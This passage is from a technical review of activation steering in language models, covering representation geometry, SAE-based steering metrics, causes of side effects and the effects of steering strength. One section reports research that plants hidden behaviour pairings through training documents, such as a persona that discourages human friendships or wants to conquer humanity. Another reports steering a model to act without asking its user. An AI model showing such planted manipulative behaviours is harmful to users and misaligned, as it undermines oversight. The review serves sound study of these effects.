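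This kind of selectivity covers only the odds between the two words in a pair. Before steering, the model's most likely next word after "Long live the" was "king". At the lowest steering strength, it was "Queen", with a capital letter. The model already preferred "king" to "King" but "Queen" to "queen", so shifting probability from male words to female ones also shifted some towards capitalized words. The definition applies only to concepts that pairs of single words can express, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that truthfulness has no such pairs. Park and colleagues also don't cover the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

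*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* raises the more serious objection that almost any two concepts look orthogonal under this inner product. The inner product amounts to "whitening" the unembedding vectors, which means rescaling them until they vary equally in every direction. Random vectors with n entries have cosines of about 1/√n, or 0.02 for the 2,048 entries of Gemma-2B. When the critics repeated a follow-up study by Park's group on that model, joy and sadness came out orthogonal, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated objects also came out orthogonal, as did concepts in a model with random, untrained unembedding vectors.

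Near-orthogonality is therefore poor evidence that training made a model represent concepts separately. But if v_W·g_Z is close to zero, the edit still barely changes the odds for Z at the last step, even if the product is small only because the space has many dimensions.

Departures from orthogonality are more informative. Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Language Representations Interact*, applied the causal inner product to 28 language pairs in three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. They accept that whitening alone can make concepts look orthogonal, so they focus on the pairs that still overlap. The overlaps reflected similarities between the languages. Concepts involving German also overlapped with capitalisation, which makes sense because German capitalises its nouns. Adding the language vectors shifted the odds of individual words as expected but gave only limited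 control over the text the models generated.

### The argument from separate directions to separate control

According to Lee and colleagues, many papers use the linear representation hypothesis as an assumption that justifies probes, steering vectors and similar tools. The argument that separate directions should give selective control needs four premises:

1. Each concept has a probe or feature that tracks it and ignores the others.
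2. The vector that reads a concept is also the right vector to add in order to change it.
3. The vectors for different concepts are orthogonal, so moving along one doesn't change the amount along another.
4. Later layers keep these amounts apart, so each one affects only its own concept in the output.

If all four were true, steering along one vector would change one concept. The evidence so far weakens the middle two. Reading vectors and steering vectors are different objects, and converting between them requires choosing an inner product. In the two-entry example, (1, 0) is the correct vector for reading formality but the wrong one for changing it. Orthogonality is easy to find in high dimensions and depends on how one measures angles. We need experiments to find out whether features track single concepts and whether later layers keep those concepts separate.

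### Reading four concepts at once

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested both on the same sentences. They wrote a grammar that generates sentences with known labels for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. The training set had 382,459 sentences and the test set 1,007. They could also use the grammar to control how often two values occurred together, for instance by making more of the science sentences positive.

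They ran these sentences through two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the activations. An SAE is a network that represents an activation using a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept.

Two sets of scores from research on learned representations measure how well this works. The *mean correlation coefficient* (MCC) finds, for each concept, the single feature whose activation correlates with it most strongly, and averages those correlations. An MCC of 1 means that every concept has a feature that tracks it perfectly. The other set, *DCI-ES*, starts from a table of how useful each feature is for predicting each concept. Mueller and colleagues used four of its scores:

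- *Disentanglement* is 1 minus the entropy of a feature's usefulness across the concepts. With four concepts and logarithms to base 4, a feature that helps to predict only one concept scores 1, and a feature that is equally useful for all four scores 0.
- *Completeness* is the same calculation for one concept across all features. It is high when a single feature carries the concept. (It has nothing to do with completeness as a measure of how fully an edit changes its target.)
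- *Informativeness* is how accurately a classifier can predict the concept from all the features together.
- *Explicitness* is high when even a very simple classifier can do this.

The SAEs scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, and low on completeness. Most features tracked one concept, but each concept was spread over many features. A probe restricted to a few features generally stopped improving much after about ten, but with the standard type of SAE even 50 weren't enough. This explains why MCC, which allows only one feature per concept, was well below 1. Ordinary probes had a higher MCC than the SAEs until the correlation between concepts in the training data reached 0.9.

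The premise that each concept has its own probe or feature therefore held fairly well, at least for these concepts. Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective as a result. They thought that if it failed, it would be because one feature was too small a part of its concept to change it.

### Steering one feature at a time

To test this, they took the feature that correlated best with each concept value and set it to five times its largest activation in the training data. They then converted the features back into an activation, added back the SAE's reconstruction error so that the edit was the only change, and let the forward pass continue. They used probes on the final layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed.

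Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in the log-odds of value j after steering the feature for value i. The two scores are

selectivity of feature i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out i itself and the other values of the same concept, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity compares a feature's effect on its own concept with its effects on the others. Independence compares the effect that a concept's own feature has on it with the effects that other features have on it. Because the denominators exclude the target, the scores have no upper limit. A selectivity of 1 means that the target moved as far as all the other concepts' values combined.

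The table gives the mean scores, with the best single score in brackets. Correlation is how strongly positive sentiment and science went together in the SAE's training data. A Top-K SAE keeps only a fixed number of features active, and an SSAE learns from differences between activations.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
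| ReLU (standard) | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU (standard) | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

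Steering raised the log-odds of the target, but every mean selectivity score is below 1. The scores slightly overstate the problem because each denominator adds up seven to nine small effects, drawn from the eleven values of the four concepts. For a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the unrelated values moved 3.4 times as far as the target in total, or a little under half as far each. That is still a large side effect for a feature that seemed to track only one concept.

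Correlated training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. Raising the correlation from 0.1 to 0.9 made the Top-K SAE less selective in Pythia and more selective in Gemma, and changed the standard SAE very little.

Another possible cause is the choice of features. Earlier research had suggested that the features that detect a concept in the input may differ from those that control it in the output. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with the features estimated to influence the final-layer probe most. The effects were much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower.

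### Why additive effects can still be unselective

One might suspect that the features interfere with each other in later layers. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two features in the same forward pass. If the features for i and j are disjoint, then

change in i with both = change in i with feature i alone + change in i with feature j alone

They compared the sum with the actual change for positive sentiment and for science, at five strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the largest training activation. The sum predicted the change with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE and both models.

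So the features were disjoint but unselective. This is possible because disjointness allows the last term of the equation to take any value, whereas selective control requires it to be zero. If feature j always raises the log-odds of i by 2, its effect is perfectly additive, but it is still a side effect.

The implication can also fail in the other direction, because two edits can each be selective from a given starting point and still interact. Suppose formality is h₁ + h₁h₂, sentiment is h₂, and h₁ and h₂ both start at zero. Raising h₁ by 1 changes only formality, and raising h₂ by 1 changes only sentiment. Raising both by 1 increases formality by 2, although their separate effects on formality add up to 1.

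The SSAEs' R² of 1.00 is unsurprising, because Mueller and colleagues trained them on the final layer, which the probes also read. An SAE's decoder and a probe's log-odds score are both linear, so the effects of edits at that layer must be additive. The results for the other SAEs are more informative, because those edits were in the middle layer and the later layers could have made their effects interact.

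Disjointness is useful even without selectivity. If effects add up, a researcher can measure each vector's side effects once and predict those of any combination. The researcher might also be able to correct side effects. In the example with two entries, subtracting half of the sentiment vector from the formality vector gives (1, −0.5), which changes only formality. This correction also requires effects to grow in proportion to strength, and Mueller and colleagues didn't try it.

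The experiment has other limits. The sentences come from a grammar and are much less varied than ordinary text, there are only four concepts, and both models are small. The selectivity scores all come from edits at one strength, five times a feature's normal maximum, which may produce activations unlike any the final-layer probes saw in training. The probes were accurate on their own concepts and at chance on the others, but only on unedited sentences. The scores could well change with a weaker edit or a different judge. Whatever the exact scores, high disentanglement and additive effects can coexist with poor selectivity.

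### Does readability predict control?

Concepts that are easier to read might still be easier to steer, even if a readable concept isn't always easy to steer selectively.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, found support for this. They built difference-in-means vectors for 38 data sets covering personas, truthfulness and safety, in six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. To measure how well the examples of a behaviour separate from the counterexamples, they used a signal-to-noise ratio:

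SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance of the examples + total variance of the counterexamples)

Steerability was the slope of the model's preference for the target answer against steering strength. Across data sets and layers, the correlation between SNR and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. It was still 0.74 after controlling for differences between data sets, and also after controlling for differences between layers.

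Some of this relationship could be due to vector length, because if the vectors keep their natural length, a longer v raises both the SNR and the effect of each unit of strength. But the average cosine between v and the individual pairs, which doesn't depend on the length of v, predicted steerability almost as well (0.63 to 0.82). Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that good separation indicates that v has recovered the true direction of the behaviour. In simulated data where they knew that direction, SNR correlated at 0.91 with how closely v matched it. They measured how strongly a vector changes its target, but not whether it changes anything else.

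Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, found a much weaker link when they compared layers. They used hospital discharge notes that expert coders had assigned to 17 broad groups of disease, such as circulatory or respiratory. In all eleven models they tested, a single SAE feature distinguished one group from the rest fairly well, and about equally well at almost every depth. They then steered each model towards the correct group at every layer and measured the probability of the correct answer.

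In all five Qwen models, the best layer for steering was different from the layer where the groups were most separable. The best layers for steering were about 60 to 85% of the way through the network. In Qwen3-8B-Base, steering at these layers moved the probability by up to 0.283, compared with 0.022 at other depths where the concept was essentially as easy to read.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Readability hardly varied between layers in the clinical models, so it could not have predicted much about where steering would work. Bhattarai and Alhanai also used a more sensitive measure, since SNR can keep rising after a classifier is close to its best score. Together, the results seem to suggest that poor separation is a sign that a vector may not work, but good separation doesn't show which layer is best.

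Language shows another difference between reading a concept and controlling it. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for the direction that best separates two languages in seven models, and steered along it. In Qwen 3.5-2B, the language vector produced text that was 99.4% Chinese, compared with 2.7% for a random vector of the same length. But the layers at which steering worked varied with the model, the pair of languages and the direction of the change. Reversing the sign of an axis doesn't affect how well it distinguishes English from Chinese, but steering towards English was easier than steering away from it in every model. In Qwen 3.5-9B, 82.5% of outputs across all layers and steering strengths switched from Chinese to English without becoming repetitive, compared with 6.6% from English to Chinese.

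Srivastav also tested whether changing the language affected other abilities, using 200 school science questions and Qwen 3.5-2B. Without steering, the model answered 92% correctly. With moderate steering, it reasoned in Chinese 98% of the time and its accuracy fell to 80.5%, mostly because some responses no longer contained an answer in the required format. Of the responses that contained one, 92.5% were correct. When simply asked for Chinese, the model answered 85.5% correctly but reasoned in Chinese only 70.5% of the time. With strong steering, every response was in Chinese and none contained a valid answer.

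## Why a vector for one concept carries others

A steering vector for formality might also make a model's answers more cheerful, for three likely reasons. The formal examples used to compute the vector may have been more cheerful than the casual ones. The model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. Or later layers may use formality when they compute how cheerful the answer should be. Better examples would help only with the first of these.

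### Uneven examples

The weighted sum h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + …, with a value f and a direction w for each concept, shows how the choice of examples affects a difference-in-means vector. The directions are the same for every example, so the mean of h over a set is the mean value of each concept times its direction. Let P be the examples with the target concept and N the examples without it. Subtracting one mean from the other gives

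v = (mean of f₁ over P − mean of f₁ over N)w₁ + (mean of f₂ over P − mean of f₂ over N)w₂ + …

Every concept whose mean value differs between the two sets ends up in the vector, in proportion to that difference.

Suppose the target is positive sentiment, with a value of 1 in P and 0 in N. Formality is 1 for formal text and 0 for casual text. If 90% of the positive examples and 30% of the negative ones are formal, then

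v = (1 − 0)w_sentiment + (0.9 − 0.3)w_formality = w_sentiment + 0.6w_formality

Adding v once makes the text more positive, but it also moves the activation 60% of the way from casual to formal. Using more examples in the same proportions would not change the 0.6. The formality term becomes zero when both sets have the same share of formal examples, even if that share isn't half. For example, 60% in both sets gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0.

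Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested how an uneven mix of topics in the example prompts affects steering vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. They grouped the prompts into five topics and built two data sets of equal size, one with the natural mix of topics and one with about 90% of its examples from a single topic. Each steering vector was the mean activation for one concept minus the average of the means for all the concepts. With the skewed data, the vector had a cosine of 0.849 with the topic direction, so that direction accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. The steering score, which combines expression of the concept with fluency and relevance, fell from 0.565 to 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 2. Deleting the topic direction from the vector raised the score to 0.583, so the topic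 seems to explain the whole loss.

Balancing requires examples of every combination of the two concepts, and some combinations are rare. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes this problem for warmth and sycophancy. Some examples meant to show only one of the traits showed both, and hardly any were warm without being sycophantic.

A combination can also be missing from the data altogether. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. The model almost always answered that it follows, so it got nearly all the valid conclusions right and all 4,957 contradictions wrong. They built a steering vector from the difference between activations on correct and incorrect answers. Because the data had no correct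 answers on contradictions and few incorrect answers on valid conclusions, the vector contains a preference for a label.

When Yuan and Vlachos applied the vector only to the kinds of question the model had failed, accuracy on them rose to 100%. When they applied it to kinds the model had already mastered, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4% because the model called valid conclusions contradictions. They suggest balancing the correct and incorrect answers within each label, but this model had never correctly identified a contradiction, so its own answers could not supply correct examples for that label.

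### Where in the text the activations come from

The values f also change from token to token, so a vector's contents depend on where in the text a researcher reads the activations. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, varied this choice but always added the vector in the same way. They tested Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 20 targets, including mentioning dogs or coffee, writing with many emojis, and refusing to answer. They took activations from a prompt asking for the behaviour, an answer showing it, or both, and either used the activation at the last token or averaged over all tokens.

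The table gives the share of steered answers that showed the target and remained readable, averaged over the three models.

| Source text | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| Prompt and answer | 24.8% | 42.6% |
| Answer only | 21.6% | 19.8% |

These figures are somewhat optimistic, because Ye and colleagues kept the best layer and strength for each condition. The ranking is still surprising, because finished answers gave the weakest vectors even though they contain the behaviour itself. Ye and colleagues favour the explanation that the last token of a prompt represents what the model is about to do, while the tokens of an answer mostly represent what it has already done.

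They tested this on 16 tasks with one-word answers, such as giving the antonym of "big". Once the model has written "small", the task is finished. Vectors from just before the answer worked far better than vectors from text that included it. In the main experiment, they also took the vectors built on prompts with answers and removed the direction typical of activations just before an answer. Success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points, so those vectors had worked partly because they carried the same preparation to act.

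Activations from just before an answer also contain unrelated material, such as the question and the chat format. Ye and colleagues compared prompts that mention a target concept with controls that have the same question and unfinished reply but don't mention the target. One of the prompts asks for sentences about dogs and ends with the unfinished reply "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". The last-token activations of prompt and control had an average cosine similarity of 0.77 in Gemma, 0.82 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama, so much of each activation had nothing to do with the target.

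Subtracting the control's activation cancels whatever the two prompts share, just as balanced data does. Using controls instead of ordinary negative examples raised the success rate of difference-in-means vectors from 60% to 86% in Gemma, from 58% to 73% in Qwen and from 35% to 55% in Llama. The evidence that these vectors carry less of other concepts is indirect, because the scores measure only the target concept and readability.

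### Crowding

With perfectly balanced examples, v would point along w₁ alone. Adding v could still change other concepts, because a space with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to each other. If a model represents more than m concepts, some of their directions must overlap. Shi and colleagues call this *superposition* if the concepts' values can still be recovered from the activation.

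The smallest interesting case has three concepts in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two is −½. If later layers read each concept along its own direction, the reading for the first is

w₁·h = f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃

Adding w₁ to h raises the reading of concept 1 by 1 and lowers the readings of concepts 2 and 3 by ½ each. No vector in the plane can change the reading of concept 1 alone, because it would have to be orthogonal to both w₂ and w₃, and only the zero vector is.

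A network can tolerate such overlap if few concepts are present at once. Suppose only concept 1 is present, with a value of 1. The readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, turns them into 1, 0 and 0, which are the correct values for the three concepts.

Steering can undo this protection by adding a concept to an activation that already contains another. If h = w₂ and a researcher adds αw₁, the readings before the ReLU are

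concept 1: α − ½
concept 2: 1 − ½α

At α = 1, both concepts have a reading of ½. At α = 2, concept 1 has a reading of 1.5 and concept 2 has a reading of 0, even though the vector was exactly the direction for concept 1.

Real models have far more dimensions, and this makes the overlap between any two concepts much smaller. For n directions of length one in m dimensions, Shi and colleagues give a lower limit on the largest overlap:

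largest |wᵢ·wⱼ| ≥ √((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three concepts in a plane, the limit is ½, so spacing them 120 degrees apart is the best possible arrangement. For 40,960 concepts in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 0.015. Overlaps this small can still add up. In this second case, pushing one concept by 1 changes the others by amounts whose squares sum to at least 9 on average.

If crowding were the only cause, changing one concept would slightly change very many others, which might look like a general loss of quality. Crowding doesn't require two particular concepts, such as warmth and sycophancy, to overlap much. A model may still place related concepts close together, but that would be due to how it learned them, not a lack of room.

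### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

In *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use overlap to explain why the same vector can work on one prompt and fail on another. They keep the linear representation hypothesis but, unlike Park and colleagues, don't assume causally separable concepts can be made orthogonal. They work in an idealised space where each point corresponds to one output, and assume the difference between any two points is a sum of contributions from different concepts.

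For a given prompt, let r be the model's normal answer and r_c a fluent answer that shows the target concept. The ideal steering vector for this prompt is d = r_c − r. Each concept's contribution to d has a part along d and a part at right angles to it. Since d has no part at right angles to itself, those sideways parts must cancel:

(sideways part of the target) + (sum of the sideways parts of all other concepts) = 0

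A steering vector computed from many prompts won't point exactly along d for this prompt, and the deviation disturbs the balance. The concept should appear sooner if the deviation is toward the target's sideways part, and later or not at all if it is toward the others. Gao and colleagues reduce the sideways directions to a plane and call the favourable range of angles a sensitive sector. This gives three cylindrical coordinates: the distance along d, the distance from it, and the angle around it.

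According to the hypothesis, one can estimate the size of the deviation but can't tell from d which sector it falls in, because different combinations of concepts can produce the same d when there are more concepts than dimensions. In the example with three directions, w₁ = −w₂ − w₃, so if d equals w₁, the ideal answer may have more of concept 1, or less of both concept 2 and concept 3.

Gao and colleagues tested the hypothesis with 100 concepts on two older models, Gemma-2B and Llama 2 7B, and repeated the tests on Qwen2.5-14B. In one experiment, they estimated d for each prompt and shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to d. The target concept then appeared only at higher strengths, but the text stayed coherent for longer. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but shrinking one part also shortens the whole vector, and we would expect both effects from a shorter vector.

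Another experiment gives more direct evidence that the angle matters. For Gemma, the researchers optimised vectors that make a chosen sentence more probable, used them to find an axis and a plane for each prompt, and measured the loss (low when the sentence is probable) at many points around the axis. The mean loss varied by 0.51 between angles, but by only 0.07 around randomly chosen axes. It varied by 6.05 along the axis, so the angle affects the loss much less than the distance along the axis does.

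They also checked whether prompts with similar d begin to show the concept at similar strengths, and found almost no correlation (−0.034). This fits the claim that d doesn't reveal the sector, although noisy measurements could also hide a real relationship.

Gao and colleagues describe the hypothesis as a conceptual framework rather than a directly verifiable property. Its relevance to side effects is also limited so far, because their judge model labelled each output as normal, related to the target or corrupted, and they didn't measure any auxiliary concepts. Their results therefore concern how reliably steering works, and the overlap between concepts is an assumption.

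### Shared processing in later layers

Side effects can also arise in the layers after the edit. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), an edit at layer 16 produced a smooth, regular change in the activations as far as layer 31. If a model has learned that two behaviours go together, these later layers could turn a change in one into a change in the other.

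In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) taught a model associations of this kind. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on ordinary web text mixed with 1,000 documents about an invented character who has two unrelated behaviours. One such character, Ducky, explains science in the style of a rubber duck and persuades people to give up their human friends. They repeated the training with two other characters. After this training, the models still showed little or no sign of either behaviour.

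Hahm and colleagues then computed a difference-in-means vector for one behaviour and added it to the activations at a single layer. With a suitable layer and strength, every answer showed the steered behaviour. Many answers to other questions also showed the character's second behaviour. To check whether the two vectors simply overlapped, they projected the second behaviour's direction out of the first vector and steered again. The last two columns give the highest share of answers that showed the second behaviour.

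| Character | Steered behaviour | Second behaviour | Original vector | Direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acaciawl | prefers owls | prefers acacia trees | 60% | 70% |
| Quanquer | is interested in quantum research | wants to conquer humanity | 90% | 80% |
| Ducky | talks like a rubber duck | discourages human friendships | 70% | 60% |

Each percentage is the maximum over 32 layers and every strength tested, with only ten answers per setting. The figures therefore overstate the typical effect, and a 10-point difference is a single answer. But choosing the best setting doesn't fully explain the effect, because the second behaviour never appeared when Hahm and colleagues ran the same kind of search on the model without the document training.

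The experiment rules out the simplest explanation, that the steering vector worked only because it overlapped with the measured direction for the second behaviour. The vector might still have contained that behaviour in another form. The model might represent the behaviour along several directions, of which the difference in means captured one. Or the vector might contain a direction for the character as a whole. Answers about owls would then activate the model's representation of Acaciawl, making the character an unbalanced concept in the examples, and removing the acacia direction would leave most of the character direction in place.

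The comparison with the model without document training doesn't settle the question either, because Hahm and colleagues computed a new vector from that model, so both the vector and the later layers were different. One could separate the two by adding that model's owl vector to the trained model. If the preference for acacias still appeared, the cause would have to be how the trained model processes the vector.

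Prompting gives further evidence that the association is in the model and not only in the vector. Hahm and colleagues instructed the trained models to show the first behaviour, without mentioning the second. The second still appeared in 56% of answers for Acaciawl, 47% for Quanquer and 45% for Ducky. The same prompts never produced it in the model without the document training. Hahm and colleagues leave the mechanism to future work and don't know whether ordinary training on large amounts of text creates similar associations.

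In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) found a possible case of this in a model without planted associations. Yap steered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B towards five traits, including autonomy, persistence and eagerness to use tools, in 50 tasks where the model could use tools or ask the user for help. All five vectors mainly changed how readily the model acted by itself instead of asking. The vectors for tool use and willingness to take risks were almost orthogonal (a cosine of −0.017), yet both reduced the number of questions to the user by a similar amount.

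This is weaker evidence than it appears. Yap measured autonomy as the absence of questions to the user and deference as their presence, so those two scores had to move in opposite directions. With the risk vector, the model made no tool calls in 70% of the tasks, compared with 38% without steering. It may have asked fewer questions because it was working less well.

### Telling the causes apart

To find the cause of a side effect, a researcher can first rebuild the vector from examples that are balanced for the auxiliary concept. If the side effect remains, the next step is to measure the auxiliary concept at the edited layer, immediately after adding the balanced vector. In the simplest cases, the results would be:

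| Cause | Side effect with a balanced vector | Auxiliary concept at the edited layer |
|---|---|---|
| Uneven examples | disappears | unchanged |
| Overlapping directions | remains | changes at once |
| Shared processing | remains | unchanged, but changes in later layers |

Measurements in later layers alone can't separate overlap from shared processing. Ong and colleagues, for example, measured the other behaviours four or five layers after the edit, where either overlap or shared processing could have changed them. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) measures how widely an edit spreads by counting the later features it changes. Comparing such a count with the change at the edited layer would show how much of the spread happens in later layers.

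The probe at the edited layer, like the validation probes of Canby and colleagues, needs balanced training data. Even then, it can miss a direction that later layers use, and overlap would then be mistaken for shared processing.

Two sets of examples can be balanced for a concept in their text and still differ in how strongly they activate it in the model. In a model trained on the Ducky documents, an explanation of photosynthesis in a rubber duck's voice might raise the activation for discouraging friendships, though the text never mentions friends. The difference in means would then include that concept. Researchers can check for this before steering by running a probe for that concept on the activations of both sets and comparing its average outputs.

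## How effects grow with steering strength

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) worked out how the effects of a difference-in-means vector change as the steering strength α increases. They proved most of their results for a simplified model and then tested them on real ones.

### A model simple enough to solve

The simplified model has no layers after the edit. It stores one activation h for each context (the text so far) and multiplies h by a matrix to get a score for every possible next token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results.

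Taimeskhanov and colleagues assume that every token belongs to exactly one concept and that a context contains tokens of only one concept. A token is more likely after contexts of its own concept, and nothing else about the context matters. They also assume perfect training, so that the model's probabilities equal the frequencies in its training data. None of these assumptions holds for real text, but they make the effect of α easy to calculate.

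Because the scores are linear in h, adding αv changes the score of token z by α times the difference between its average score after positive contexts and after negative ones. With perfect training, the scores are log probabilities plus a constant that cancels in the softmax. The change is therefore αM(z), where

M(z) = (mean of log p(z) after positive contexts) − (mean of log p(z) after negative contexts)

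Taimeskhanov and colleagues call M the log-odds of the token. It is positive for tokens of the target concept and zero or negative for all others. Steering multiplies each probability by exp(αM) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

p_α(z) = p(z) exp(αM(z)) / (sum of p(z′) exp(αM(z′)) over all tokens z′)

Suppose the target concept is joy, the negative contexts are sad ones, and the prompt is "After the match she felt". The table shows made-up values for four possible next tokens, of which "delighted" and "happy" are the target tokens.

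| Token | M | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delighted | 2 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| happy | 1 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| tired | 0 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| sad | −1 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Both target tokens | | 0.30 | 0.72 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Average M | | 0.10 | 1.07 | 1.67 | 1.96 |

"Happy" is a target token, but at α = 4 it is much less likely than without steering. Its factor, exp(α), grows with α, but the factor for "delighted", exp(2α), grows faster, so probability shifts from "happy" to "delighted".

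### Why most tokens rise and then fall

The rate at which a token's probability changes with α is

p_α(z) × (M(z) − average M)

The average weights each token's M by its current probability. A token's probability rises while its M is above the average, peaks when the two are equal, and then falls. The average always increases with α, because steering moves probability towards tokens with a high M, so each token's probability can peak only once. "Happy" has an M of 1, so its probability peaks at 0.304 when the average reaches 1, at α ≈ 0.93.

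As the steering strength α increases, each token's probability rises and then falls, except that tokens with the highest M always become more likely and those with the lowest M always become less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than target tokens. In the example, "tired" peaks at α ≈ −0.12, so positive steering only makes it less likely.

The position of the peak also depends on the prompt. After "At the funeral she felt", the probabilities might be 0.05 for "delighted", 0.05 for "happy", 0.2 for "tired" and 0.7 for "sad", so the average M starts at −0.55. With the same steering vector, "tired" rises from 0.20 to 0.24 at α ≈ 0.57, then falls to 0.06 at α = 2. Weak steering towards joy can make an unrelated concept more likely because the other words share the probability that "sad" loses. No single strength suits every prompt, which is one reason some methods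 set the strength separately for each token.

### How a whole concept changes

The second result concerns the total probability F of all the tokens that belong to a concept. Its rate of change is

F × (1 − F) × (average M inside the concept − average M outside it)

For the target concept, the last factor is always positive, so F always increases. The first two factors make the increase slow when F is near 0 or 1 and faster in between, so the curve is S-shaped. In the first example, the total for joy is 0.01, 0.07, 0.30, 0.72 and 0.94 at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

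If all of a concept's tokens have a lower M than every other token, the concept's probability falls throughout as steering strength increases. If a concept contains neither the token with the highest M nor the one with the lowest, its probability goes to zero, as it does for "tired" in the table. This follows from the theorem's formula, in which the change in probability approaches minus the original probability. The paper's prose instead describes a return to the unsteered probability, but the proof supports the formula.

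Park and colleagues predicted that the probability of an off-target concept would stay constant. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suspect the disagreement comes from different assumptions and a different definition of a concept's probability. The two results are compatible if one looks at odds within a concept, because steering multiplies the odds between two tokens by exp(α × the difference in their M). If "tired" and "hungry" both have an M of 0, the odds between them stay the same even while both become very unlikely.

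A test that only samples text could miss this decline. If a concept's tokens are too rare to appear in the samples, their probability can fall tenfold without changing the measured frequency. Comparing probabilities directly is a more sensitive test for side effects.

### How the loss changes

The third result is about the model's general quality, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues measure by the cross-entropy loss. This is the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next in the training data, so it is low when the model predicts the text well. For small α, the loss rises by approximately

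½ × (variance of M) × α²

with the variance averaged over contexts. In the example, the average of M is 0.1 and the average of M² is 0.9, so the variance is 0.9 − 0.01 = 0.89 and the loss rises by about 0.445α². At α = 0.1 the exact increase is 0.0045, as the approximation predicts. At α = 1 it is 0.48 instead of 0.445, and at α = 4 it is 5.3 instead of 7.1, so the quadratic law holds only near zero.

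If the model is perfectly trained, this increase in loss equals the KL divergence that Luo and colleagues used to match their control vectors. They write ½ × (variance of M) × α² as ½c²vᵀFv.

When α is small, the target concept's probability changes in proportion to α, while the loss changes in proportion to α². In the example, doubling α from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the gain in joy, from 0.038 to 0.079, but quadruples the added loss, from 0.0045 to 0.018. A weak edit therefore does little harm to general quality relative to how much it changes the target concept.

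Side effects on particular concepts, however, grow in proportion to α when α is small. Near α = 0, the probability of "sad" falls by 0.33 per unit of α and that of "tired" by 0.04, while that of joy rises by 0.37. Halving a small α halves all three changes, so the edit becomes weaker but no more selective. Lowering the strength can't correct a difference in a vector's M between an auxiliary concept and the average token.

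### Very large strengths

Real transformers differ from the simplified model when α is large, because they normalise their activations. Most current models use RMSNorm, which rescales a vector to a fixed length and then multiplies each entry by a learned weight. Just before the model computes its scores, the activation is

h + αv + R(α)

where R(α) is everything the later layers have added. Each layer normalises its input, so its output can't exceed a certain size however large α becomes. R(α) therefore has a fixed bound, while αv grows without limit. After the final normalisation, only the direction of v matters.

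An example with two-entry activations, leaving out R, shows this. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), and let two prompts have the activations (5, 0) and (0, 5). At α = 100, the steered activations, scaled to length one, are (0.63, 0.78) and (0.58, 0.82). Both now point almost exactly along v, even though the original activations were at right angles.

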